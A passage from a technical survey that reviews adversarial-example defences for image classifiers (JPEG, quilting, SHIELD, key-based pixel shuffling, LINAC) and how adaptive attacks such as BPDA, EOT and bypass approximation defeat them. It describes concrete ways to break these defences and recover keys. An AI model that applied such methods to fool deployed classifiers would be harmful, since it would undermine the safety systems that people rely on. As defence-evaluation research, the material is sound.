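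In the first test, they applied the transformations to an ordinary ResNet-50, whose accuracy on clean images was 76%. Cropping gave 40% to 60% accuracy on attacked images, and total variation minimisation and quilting gave 30% to 40%. For the second test, they retrained the network on transformed images but reused the attacks computed on the original network. With quilting, 80% to 90% of these attacks failed against the retrained network. Combining cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting on another network gave an accuracy of about 71% under attack and 75% without.

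The third test was harder because the attacker had access to the retrained network itself. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last column shows results for a rival method, ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on FGSM images computed against several other networks.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
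| FGSM | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 22.2 |

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the transformations, because the attacker did not know about them, whereas no part of the rival method was hidden. They call the first and third tests grey-box and the second black-box, but the attacker was unaware of the preprocessing in all three.

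Guo and colleagues call total variation minimisation and quilting "very effective", but describe bit-depth reduction and JPEG as "weak defenses" in the third test. JPEG did improve with retraining in the second test, but so did every other transformation. The paper therefore poorly supports the claim that JPEG protects a classifier, although its ranking of the transformations is easily lost in a summary. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021), for instance, pairs JPEG with total variation minimisation and credits one technique for random transformations with breaking both. JPEG at a fixed quality isn't random, and a different attack broke it.

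### Why the transformations looked hard to attack

Guo and colleagues thought that a transformation's strength depends on whether an attacker can build it into the attack. They expected a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, to be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. Total variation minimisation and quilting are harder to differentiate, because the first requires solving an optimisation problem and the second picks patches from a list.

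They also thought that randomness would help. An attacker who can't predict the random choices has to find a perturbation that works across the range of images the transformation might produce, which is harder than fooling the classifier on one image. They inferred that randomness was "particularly crucial" from the third test, in which the three random transformations had done best.

That inference is weak. The attackers in the experiments computed their gradients on the network alone, so they never had to cope with the randomness. The results show that perturbations computed without the transformation often fail once it is applied, but they provide very little evidence about an attacker who plans for it. Guo and colleagues left attacks designed against their transformations to future work.

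Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined that work in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design, and they treat missing gradients and random gradients as separate obstacles, each with its own remedy.

### BPDA: a substitute for the missing gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD needs is a product of two factors:

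∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

The second factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the processed image z, which an informed attacker can compute because the classifier is an ordinary network. J(x), the matrix of derivatives of g, describes how each output pixel responds to a tiny change in each input pixel. If g rounds, J(x) is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero there too, whatever the second factor is.

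BPDA, which Liu and colleagues used to test their own quantisation tables, replaces only J(x). The attacker takes the derivatives of a differentiable function h that behaves roughly like g:

J_h(x)ᵀ · ∇L(f(z), y), still evaluated at z = g(x)

The forward pass still runs the real g. In the simplest case, g is meant to return something close to its input, as a compressor or denoiser does. The attacker can then use h(x) = x, whose derivative matrix is the identity, so the formula reduces to the gradient of the undefended classifier at the processed image.

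The method works even on a single number. Suppose that g rounds to one decimal place and that the classifier assigns class A below 0.55 and class B above it. The input x = 0.52 belongs to class A, and g rounds it to 0.5, so the classifier is right. The loss is log(1 + exp(10(z − 0.55))), which grows as z moves towards class B. Its slope at z = g(x) = 0.5 is about 3.8. The gradient with respect to x is this slope multiplied by the derivative of g. Because g is flat around 0.52, its derivative is 0, so the gradient is also 0 and PGD does not move x.

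With the identity as the substitute, the attacker multiplies 3.8 by 1 instead of 0. The result is positive, so the attacker increases x. A step of 0.04 takes x to 0.56, which g rounds to 0.6, and the classifier returns class B. A step of 0.02 reaches only 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5. But the substitute gradient is still 3.8 there, so a second step of 0.02 takes x to 0.56.

Rounding has not made this classifier any more robust. Every input below 0.55 rounds to 0.5 or less and every input above it rounds to 0.6 or more, so the defended and undefended classifiers give the same answers and differ only in their gradients.

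A substitute gradient is only approximately right, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 in their experiments. They also warn against using the substitute in the forward pass, which made the attack far less effective against one defence and useless against another. (Shin and Song had used their smooth rounding in both directions successfully, probably because it stays so close to the real thing.)

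### EOT: averaging over the random draws

A random transformation may have perfectly good derivatives, as cropping does, but they change with every draw. The attacker wants an image that fools the classifier across the draws, so the sensible quantity to raise is the average loss over the distribution T from which the system draws its transformation t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

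∇ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇L(f(tⱼ(x)), y)

In expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others introduced in 2017, the attacker draws k transformations t₁ to tₖ, computes a gradient for each, and steps in the direction of the mean gradient. The attacker only needs to sample from the same distribution as the defended system, not predict which transformation it will draw.

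Averaging helps because the random part of the gradient tends to cancel. If the draws are independent and a pixel's gradient has standard deviation σ from one draw to the next, the mean of k draws has standard deviation σ/√k. Suppose a pixel's true average gradient is 0.2, σ is 1, and the noise is normally distributed. A single draw has the wrong sign about 42% of the time, so a PGD step based on it is not much better than guessing. With 30 draws, the standard deviation falls to 0.18 and the sign is wrong about 14% of the time, and with 100 draws, about 2% of the time.

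Evaluators typically use 10 to 30 draws, according to *Stochastic Security* (2020), which treats the average output over all draws as the classifier under test. Averaging matters for counting successes as well as for computing gradients. A random classifier may misclassify an image once by chance, so an attacker who checks only one draw can overstate the attack's success. *Stochastic Security* recommends using enough draws to approximate the average closely before counting an attack as successful.

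### What happened to the five transformations

An attacker can easily combine the two techniques against a transformation that is both random and non-differentiable, by averaging over draws and using a substitute derivative in each one. Athalye and colleagues chose their technique according to whether a transformation was random, non-differentiable or both.

| Transformation | Useful derivative | Random | Attack |
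|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | yes | yes | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | no | no | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG | no | no | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variation minimisation | no | yes | EOT and BPDA |
| Image quilting | no | yes | EOT and BPDA |

They ran the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with the InceptionV3 network. With the strongest defence in place, accuracy fell to 0% and the targeted attacks succeeded on every image. This is strong evidence that the defence fails against an informed attacker.

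The size of the perturbation is less clear. Athalye and colleagues say they used the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues considered, but they give it both as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel value and as an L2 norm 0.01 times that of the image. These figures are inconsistent. For an image of medium brightness, a ratio of 0.01 means a change of about 0.005, which is also the figure in their summary table. That is little more than one level out of 255. A change of 0.05 is about 13 levels, which would be larger than the perturbations behind Guo and colleagues' headline results. The attack is impressive with either budget, but only the smaller one could be the smallest that Guo and colleagues considered.

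Athalye and colleagues also write that Guo and colleagues "do not succeed in white-box attacks", which suggests that Guo and colleagues tried some, but they reported none. Guo and colleagues did claim that a complex and preferably random transformation would make an attack difficult even for someone who knew both the transformation and the classifier, so it was fair to test their defence against such an attacker. After corresponding with them, Athalye and colleagues added that the defence might be stronger if the attacker lacked complete information about the quilting process. Some detail of the process, such as the choice of patches, would then have to be kept secret, much like a key.

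The same techniques also worked against defences other than these five transformations. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all presented as robust to informed attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the techniques broke six of those completely and one partly.

Another of the six defences, by Xie and colleagues, also used random preprocessing. It resized each image to a random size and padded it with zeros at a random position, which allows about 12,500 combinations. In their own tests, Xie and colleagues attacked small sets of fixed combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and they considered it computationally impossible to attack many more. EOT doesn't have to cover every combination, because a random sample at each step gives a good enough average. It reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of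 0.031 (about 8/255), even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

Defense-GAN was the one defence that partly withstood attack. It replaces each picture with the closest one that an image-generating network can produce. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of the handwritten digits it attacked. Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial images that the network could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would return unchanged. They therefore attribute the remaining 55% accuracy to imperfections in the search for the closest picture, and don't regard it as real robustness.

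### When the identity is a poor substitute

The identity works for JPEG because the decompressed picture lines up with the original, pixel by pixel, and brightening a region of one usually brightens the same region of the other. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a rough match is enough. The identity fails when a transformation breaks this correspondence. If g turned the picture into a photographic negative, PGD would change every pixel in the wrong direction, and if g shifted the picture sideways, each pixel would receive the gradient for a different pixel.

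Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 at ten levels. The identity can't stand in for this encoding, because one number goes in and ten come out. Athalye and colleagues therefore built a substitute by hand, in which each of the ten outputs stays at 0 until the pixel value passes its threshold and then rises steadily instead of jumping to 1. For a network with ordinary training, the inventors' own attack had left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. BPDA with the handmade substitute left 0% at that budget and 1% at half of it.

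If a transformation is too complicated to imitate by hand, the attacker can train a neural network to imitate it. An informed attacker can run g on as many images as they like and adjust the weights of a network h to reduce the average of ‖h(x) − g(x)‖². A U-Net, a common type of image-to-image network, is a natural choice for h.

However, a close match between outputs does not guarantee useful gradients. A network that reproduced the rounding example perfectly would also reproduce its flat steps, so the gradient would again be zero. The substitute has to follow the overall trend of g while smoothing over the jumps. It also has to do this on the images the attack produces, which may look unlike the clean photographs it was trained on. When a BPDA attack fails, the tester should therefore consider whether the substitute is at fault before concluding that the defence works.

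### Combining weak transformations

Athalye and colleagues attacked the transformations one at a time, although Guo and colleagues got their best results by combining several. To justify attacking them separately, Athalye and colleagues cited *Adversarial Example Defenses*, in which He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one.

One of their cases was feature squeezing, by Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi, which uses two transformations to detect adversarial images. One reduces the number of colour levels to remove small changes to many pixels, and the other applies a median filter to remove large changes to a few. The system classifies the original picture and both squeezed versions, and rejects the picture if any two sets of predicted probabilities differ too much. He and colleagues report that it had reached 99.74% detection accuracy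 on an even mix of clean and attacked pictures, but the attackers in that test knew nothing about the defence.

He and colleagues attacked each transformation separately and then the full detector. They computed gradients through the classifier and, where there was one, the median filter. Colour reduction has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the gradient calculation and checked whether the images produced along the way still worked after colour reduction. The attacks succeeded on every image in the settings below. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbation, with pixel values between 0 and 1. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

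| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction alone (1 bit for MNIST, 3 for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 by 2 median filter alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector combining both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the combination forced the attacker to make changes 23% larger than colour reduction alone did. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed smaller changes against the combination than against colour reduction alone. This is odd because an image that passes the detector must receive almost the same prediction in all three versions, so nearly every such image should also fool the colour-reduced classifier. A weak attack can inflate a measured distortion, just as it can inflate a measured robust accuracy, and the search against colour reduction alone probably missed images with smaller changes. If so, the distortion of 0.945 overstates how much protection colour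 reduction gave.

He and colleagues suggest that combining defences helps less than expected because an image that fools one defence often fools another. With three detectors on CIFAR-10, images computed against one detector fooled another 18% to 96% of the time. Fooling all three at once required a perturbation of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, later evaded the feature-squeezing detector by running existing attacks at stronger settings.

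These results do not prove that every combination fails, and neither He and colleagues nor Athalye and colleagues report an attack on Guo and colleagues' combination of cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting. But that combination averages its prediction over random versions of the image, and EOT was designed for attacking such defences, so it would be surprising if the combination withstood it.

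### More randomness, and what it costs

Some later defences added more randomness to counter EOT. BaRT, for example, applies several of 25 transformations in random order, each with random settings. It went unbroken for about three years. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that doesn't depend on it in some principled way.

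In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested whether attacks on earlier random defences had needed EOT. Athalye and colleagues' attack on cropping had used 1,000 steps with 30 draws in each. With one draw per step and a learning rate a hundred times smaller, the attack still succeeded on 99.0% of images. Against Xie and colleagues' resizing, 200 steps with one draw per step succeeded on all images. An attacker who takes many small steps gets a new draw at each one, so the noise averages out across steps.

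EOT was worth the computation only when the defence was much more random. Gao and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to each image (standard deviation 0.5) and ran targeted attacks with 1,000 gradient computations. The attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten draws per step and 34.8% with one. So Guo and colleagues were right that randomness can hinder an attacker, but their cropping was not random enough to matter. Gao and colleagues did not repeat the test on total variation minimisation or quilting.

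*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) points out that fresh randomness can even help an attacker who can retry. A deterministic defence returns the same answer every time the same image is submitted. With a random defence, if an image fools the classifier on 5% of draws and the draws are independent, an attacker who submits it 60 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

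Gao and colleagues' main objection is that retraining the classifier weakens the defence. Enough randomness to hinder an attacker also causes mistakes on clean images, so the defender retrains the classifier on transformed ones. This makes it more invariant to the transformation, meaning that its prediction depends less on the random draw. If the prediction didn't depend on the draw at all, f(t(x)) would always equal f(x), and attacking the defended system would be the same as attacking the undefended one.

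They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts single numbers. The two classes follow bell curves centred on −1 and +1, each with standard deviation 1, and the attacker may shift a number by up to 1. The defence adds a random amount with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. They measure robustness only on inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack. The last column gives robustness over all inputs, calculated from the same formulas.

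| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Still right under attack, among those right before | Right under attack, among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

By Gao and colleagues' measure, the defence adds eleven percentage points of robustness, but retraining removes some of that gain and voting removes the rest. The last column shows that the gain arose because the random shift made the classifier wrong on more inputs before any attack, and the measure excludes those inputs. The share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack stays the same throughout. This exact equality depends on the chosen budget, but it supports Gao and colleagues' view that the apparent robustness of such defences comes from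 errors that the defences introduce.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* shows the same pattern on real images. Its appendix adds Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 pictures and runs a targeted attack with a budget of 8/255, before and after retraining on noisy pictures.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
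|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

At a noise level of 0.25, the classifier is only 14.7% accurate before retraining, barely better than guessing among ten classes, so the attack's rare success is weak evidence that the defence works. After retraining makes the classifier usable, the attack succeeds on 29.5% of pictures. Heavier noise still reduces the attack's success after retraining, but it also lowers clean accuracy. For BaRT with up to six transformations, on larger photographs, retraining raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success to nearly 100%.

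Gao and colleagues expect the same trade-off in diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it. The trade-off also changes how to interpret Guo and colleagues' second test, in which retraining on transformed images greatly improved all their defences. The attacks in that test came from a different network and took no account of the transformation. Against an informed attacker, the same retraining may well have made the classifiers easier to fool.

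## What may stay secret: SHIELD and transformations with a key

An informed attacker knows everything except what the threat model defines as secret. A defender who keeps too much secret can make a weak system look strong. Defenders have withheld random numbers drawn anew for each image, a fixed key, the trained network's weights, or even the fact that they preprocess images.

Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Fresh random numbers qualify, but a hidden algorithm doesn't, because the operator can replace it only by devising another. A key is harder to judge because the operator chooses it once and uses it for every image, which gives an attacker time to learn about it, and because how easy it is to replace depends on the design.

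### SHIELD and its random qualities

In *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) extended their earlier work on JPEG by adding all the secrets just listed except a key. SHIELD divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and compresses each one at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four copies of the ResNet-50 classifier, each retrained on images compressed at one of these qualities, then vote on the label. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 1,444 blocks, counting the partial ones at the edges, so the number of possible combinations of qualities has about 870 digits.

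In the main tests, the attacker had all the weights of the original ResNet-50 but did not know about the compression, the retraining or the vote. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Both versions of FGSM were set to 4 pixel levels.

| Defence | No attack | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Iterative FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
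| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

The abstract reports that "our approaches" eliminate up to 98% of grey-box attacks. Ordinary high-quality JPEG achieved the 98%, while SHIELD's best is 94%. Both results are against DeepFool, an attack that even JPEG at quality 100 almost completely undoes. SHIELD outperforms plain JPEG only against the two versions of FGSM.

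Das and colleagues knew about BPDA and about Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG. They objected that Shin and Song had reported only preliminary results on 1,000 images and that the attack might not work against SHIELD's greater randomness, but they did not test it on SHIELD.

### Telling the attacker more

Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) did try it, in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. Five of the six authors had also worked on SHIELD, so this was largely a team retesting its own defence.

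They used Shin and Song's smooth JPEG to get gradients through the compression. A majority vote has no useful gradient either, so they replaced it with the average of the networks' raw outputs. To deal with the random blocks, they compressed the whole image at each of the four qualities, passed each version through each of the four networks, and averaged the 16 results:

(1/16) · Σ_M Σ_q f_M( JPEG(x, q) )

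Here M runs over the networks and q over the qualities. This is EOT with a short fixed list instead of random samples. The attacker does not need to know which quality is drawn for any block, because every block comes from one of the four versions in the list.

Cornelius and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps at a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each attack targeted the label the classifier considered least likely, and counted as a success only if the classifier returned that label. They tested the original SHIELD, with its retrained networks, and a version with networks they trained from scratch. All results are percentages.

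| What the attacker has | Success, retrained | Accuracy, retrained | Success, from scratch | Accuracy, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 63.3 | – | 77.0 |
| The architecture only | 0 | 38.1 | 0 | 42.3 |
| The architecture and the defence, but no weights | 0 | 21.4 | not tested | not tested |
| The same, plus one network's weights | graph only | 20.3 | graph only | not stated |
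| Everything except the random draws | 64.3 | 1.7 | 48.9 | 2.2 |

When the attacker had all the weights, SHIELD labelled only 17 of 1,000 images correctly. The random choice of compression qualities was still secret in this test, but it evidently offered little protection.

The 0% success rates mean only that the attacker, without the weights, never got the intended label. The classifier's accuracy still fell by two thirds, from 63.3% to 21.4%. An attack that accepted any wrong label would probably have caused more errors, because that goal is easier.

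Training the networks from scratch reduced the success of the fully informed attack by about a quarter. SHIELD's four networks all began as copies of one trained ResNet-50, which saves time but leaves them similar. Cornelius and colleagues measured this similarity by treating each network's weights as one long vector and taking the cosine of the angle between pairs of vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.64 for the networks retrained from copies and 0.42 for those trained from scratch. If similar networks have similar gradients, a single perturbation can push all four towards the same label. This is a plausible explanation for the attack's lower success, but the cosine is a crude measure because reordering a network's internal units changes its weight vector without changing its outputs.

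The benefit was also limited to targeted attacks. Accuracy under the fully informed attack was about 2% regardless of how the networks were trained. Training from scratch may help an operator who worries about a specific mistake, such as a face recognition system accepting an intruder as a particular employee, but not an operator who needs correct labels.

Cornelius also found a flaw in the original tests. He had made adversarial images that fooled another implementation of SHIELD but not the published code, which cropped each image to its centre before classifying it. The crop was meant only for training, and the original attacks had not accounted for it. Further experiments showed that it contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness. The crop was in effect a secret part of the defence, unnoticed even by SHIELD's developers until Cornelius investigated. The figures in the table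 above are for SHIELD without the crop, which may be partly why the retrained version's clean accuracy is lower than the 72.1% first reported.

Cornelius and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker lacks the weights, since a company can keep its network behind a cloud service or in protected hardware. They think it less realistic to hide the use of JPEG, because an attacker can try the known defences one after another. But the weights are not a good secret by Carlini and colleagues' standard, because SHIELD's operator would have to retrain four networks on ImageNet to replace them. An attacker can also do much of the damage without the weights. Attacks computed on four of the attacker's own networks left SHIELD with 21.4% accuracy, almost the same as attacks that used one of SHIELD's networks.

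### Putting a key in front of the classifier

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a smaller secret, a key. They argued that preprocessing defences fail because the attacker usually knows as much as the defender, and that cryptographers had solved this problem by publishing the algorithm and hiding a key. The key determines a random permutation of the pixels. The operator shuffles every training image with the same permutation, trains the classifier on the shuffled images, and shuffles each incoming image the same way.

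Shuffling moves each altered pixel to a different place but leaves its value unchanged, so the whole perturbation still reaches the classifier. Any protection comes from the attacker not knowing where each pixel goes, and therefore not knowing how to change it.

Taran and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the attacks raised an ordinary classifier's error rate to 92–100% and the shuffled classifier's to 9–18%. On Fashion-MNIST, the shuffled classifier's error rate was 11% or 12% without an attack and 12–28% under attack.

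Their threat model is fairly generous to the attacker, who knows the architecture and the training data and can see the label for any image submitted. But their attacks made little use of this. They appear to have computed the perturbations on ordinary classifiers and passed the perturbed images to the shuffled ones, and they report no attack that used a guessed key or queries. The results therefore measure robustness only against an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

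Shuffling a whole image also destroys the shapes that a classifier relies on. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) report that it reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 65%. They instead cut each image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and shuffled the 48 colour values inside every block in the same secret order, which kept clean accuracy at 92%. Two other versions used the key to select half the values in each block, which one version inverted and the other encrypted.

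AprilPyone and Kiya gave the attacker the algorithm and the network's weights, but not the key or any output the network produced with it, so the attacker had to guess the key. They ran PGD through the defence with a guessed key, averaged gradients over 30 guessed keys, and attacked substitute networks trained with guessed keys. At 8/255, PGD with one guessed key succeeded on 3.3% of images against the shuffle. The encrypted variant kept 91.5% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for a fast form of adversarial training. They concluded that their method outperformed the best defences available.

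### Bypassing the key

An attacker who holds the weights has a better option than guessing. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, called it parametric bypass approximation. The attacker freezes the stolen classifier f and trains a small function h in front of it on ordinary labelled images, adjusting h to minimise the average of

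L( f(h(x)), y )

The BPDA substitutes described earlier learn to imitate the preprocessing g, so the attacker has to run g to train them. Here the attacker does not need g, only an h that turns ordinary images into something the frozen classifier f labels correctly. The attacker then runs PGD on f(h(x)).

Suppose a secret bit decides whether the operator inverts every image, and the classifier was trained on inverted images. The attacker tries h(x) = a·x + b and adjusts a and b until the classifier correctly labels the training images transformed by h, which is likely to happen near a = −1 and b = 255. The gradient through h then has the correct sign, even though the attacker has never seen an image the operator processed.

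For the block shuffle, Rusu and colleagues applied one linear layer to every block. A shuffle is a linear operation, so such a layer can reproduce or undo it exactly. The attack reduced accuracy at 8/255 from 97% to 0%, without the key and within AprilPyone and Kiya's own threat model. Attacks computed on other networks, with no knowledge of the defence, had left accuracy at 21%.

*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) states that attacks do not break key-based defences unless the key leaks. However, the bypass attack had already broken the block shuffle without a leaked key.

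### LINAC: a transformation that is harder to bypass

Rusu and colleagues had developed the bypass attack to test their own keyed defence, LINAC (lossy implicit network activation coding). For every image, LINAC trains a small neural network to predict each pixel's colour from its coordinates. A 64-bit key seeds the random number generator that sets the network's initial weights and the order of the pixels in training. Training stops after 320 steps, before the network reproduces the image exactly. LINAC then records the activity of the 256 units in a middle layer at each pixel, and the classifier receives these 256 numbers in place of the pixel's three colour values.

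With the right key, the classifier scored 93% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys on 100 images each. The random keys gave about 30% accuracy on average and 57% at best, so none was a usable replacement for the right one.

They attacked the classifier in several ways without the key. For each source of perturbations, the table gives accuracy at 8/255, counting an image as correct only if it was classified correctly under all four attack methods.

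| Where the attacker computed the perturbations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An ordinary classifier | 81.9% |
| Ten LINAC classifiers with guessed keys | 75.6% |
| Ten classifiers on LINAC's reconstructed colours, using BPDA | 51.2% |
| A classifier trained to resist small attacks | 39.2% |
| All 23 source classifiers together | 37.0% |
| The bypass | 35.3% |

Guessing keys was one of the weakest approaches. A tester who stopped there, as AprilPyone and Kiya more or less did, would have reported more than twice the accuracy that the classifier kept under the bypass.

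LINAC still resisted the bypass much better than the block shuffle did. One possible reason is that, in Rusu and colleagues' plots, the bypassed classifier has smoother boundaries between classes than the real one, so perturbations that cross its boundaries don't always cross the real ones. However, their bypass was a single convolutional layer, and a more elaborate one might follow the real boundaries more closely. They don't claim that LINAC is robust. The bypassed classifier scored 95% on clean images and 0% under PGD, so they attribute any remaining protection entirely to the transformation.

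The 35.3% also can't be compared directly with results for defences that have no key, because the attacker could not run LINAC. JPEG at quality 10 kept 2.3% under the same set of attack methods, but against an attacker who could run JPEG.

### How far the comparison with ciphers holds

Taran and colleagues recommend a key with at least as much entropy (unpredictability, measured in bits) as the image. Their shuffle meets this condition if the permutation is truly random. The 784 pixels of an MNIST image have roughly 10¹⁹³⁰ possible orders, or about 6,400 bits, while the image takes up 6,272 bits.

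Such a key is far too large to guess, but an attacker who saw the shuffled output could work it out from two images. In the first, each pixel's brightness is its row number, and in the second, its column number. After shuffling, the two values at each position give the row and column the pixel came from. Taran and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who sees this output can easily discover the key, so they require protected servers or chips to hide the output. A modern cipher, by contrast, has to withstand an attacker who chooses messages and sees them encrypted.

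Some of AprilPyone and Kiya's transformations also have few possible keys. Their smallest blocks, of 2 by 2 pixels, contain 12 colour values, and the inversion variant inverts exactly half of them, which allows only 924 keys. An attacker with the network's weights could try each key on a few clean images and keep the one that gave high accuracy. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, which AprilPyone and Kiya recommend, allow about 32 trillion keys for inversion and 10⁶¹ for shuffling.

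A huge number of keys may not help if a nearly correct key works almost as well as the correct one. In a good cipher, one wrong bit in the key makes the whole message unreadable. But a shuffle with two values swapped gives almost the right image, so an attacker with the weights could probably start from a guess and keep each swap that raises accuracy. Wrong keys also partly work in LINAC, where 30% accuracy is three times that of random guessing among ten classes.

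How an operator generates a key also matters. Rusu and colleagues generated theirs with a standard random number generator seeded with 42, a popular choice among programmers. This is harmless in a research paper that prints the key anyway, but in a deployed system an attacker could try popular seeds first and ignore almost all of the 2⁶⁴ possibilities.

Replacing a key takes a lot of work in all three schemes, because the classifier works only with the key it was trained with. AprilPyone and Kiya say that the operator can replace a key by retraining the model. A key that can be replaced only by retraining is closer to Kerckhoffs's code dictionaries, which were slow to replace, than to his keys. Taran and colleagues would give every self-driving car its own key, which would limit the damage from one leak but require training a separate classifier for each car.

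The weights depend on the key as well, which is why the bypass works. An attacker doesn't need the key itself, even if AprilPyone and Kiya are right that nobody can extract it from the model. Unlike someone attacking a cipher, who has to recover a message, someone attacking a classifier only needs one image that the classifier gets wrong.

Queries create the same difficulty. AprilPyone and Kiya tested three black-box attacks, but in each the attacker queried the network with a guessed key. They suggest using the defence in self-driving cars, with the provider storing the key. Such a car would apply the right key to anything in front of its camera, so an attacker could get the outputs that their threat model rules out. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers* reports that key-based defences are not robust to Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those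 that help, and proposes a random ensemble to fix this. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports a similar pattern for files. Preprocessing with a round of the AES cipher significantly reduced the success of attacks computed on other models, but attacking the target directly worked better, and neither kind of attack requires finding the key.

Defenders have better evidence that attacks made with one key transfer poorly to another. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cites this finding for pixel shuffling, even between networks with the same architecture, and LINAC's 75.6% is consistent with it. Poor transfer would help protect a fleet of cars with different keys, because an image that fooled one car might not fool the next, but it is little evidence of how hard the first car is to fool.

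### A long-lived key and a fresh draw

A fixed key and a fresh random draw both hide a number from the attacker, but they fail in different ways. Until the operator changes a fixed key, everything the attacker learns stays useful, and an image that fools the classifier once will fool it every time. If the number is drawn afresh for each answer, knowing one number doesn't help the attacker predict the next, but the attacker knows the distribution and can average over it, as Cornelius and colleagues did with SHIELD.

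If the transformation changes with every image, the classifier has to work for all the versions, and Gao and colleagues showed that training it to do so makes it easier to attack. A classifier with a fixed key has to work for only one version. This probably explains how AprilPyone and Kiya's block shuffle could combine 92% clean accuracy with apparently strong resistance to guessed keys, since the network was not trained to work with other keys.

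Testers sometimes treat a fixed key as if it were drawn anew each time. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) proposes a detector with a fixed secret string of bits. The attacker knows everything except the string and models it as random, with probabilities that cover several ways the defender might have generated it. AprilPyone and Kiya's average over 30 keys rests on the same idea. Averaging is the right attack on a system that draws a new key each time. Against a fixed key, averaging models an attacker who never learns anything about the key in use, whereas the bypass succeeded because the attacker learned about the key from the weights.

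A fixed rule without a key is weaker still. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) studies a defence against attackers who use neural networks to interpret a chip's power consumption. The defence distorts the measurements by a public, deterministic rule. When the attacker retrained on distorted measurements, one network's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.5%. The paper calls such a rule obfuscation, does not claim that it is secure against an adaptive attacker, and predicts that a new secret pattern drawn each time would be more resistant.

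### What a keyed defence should report

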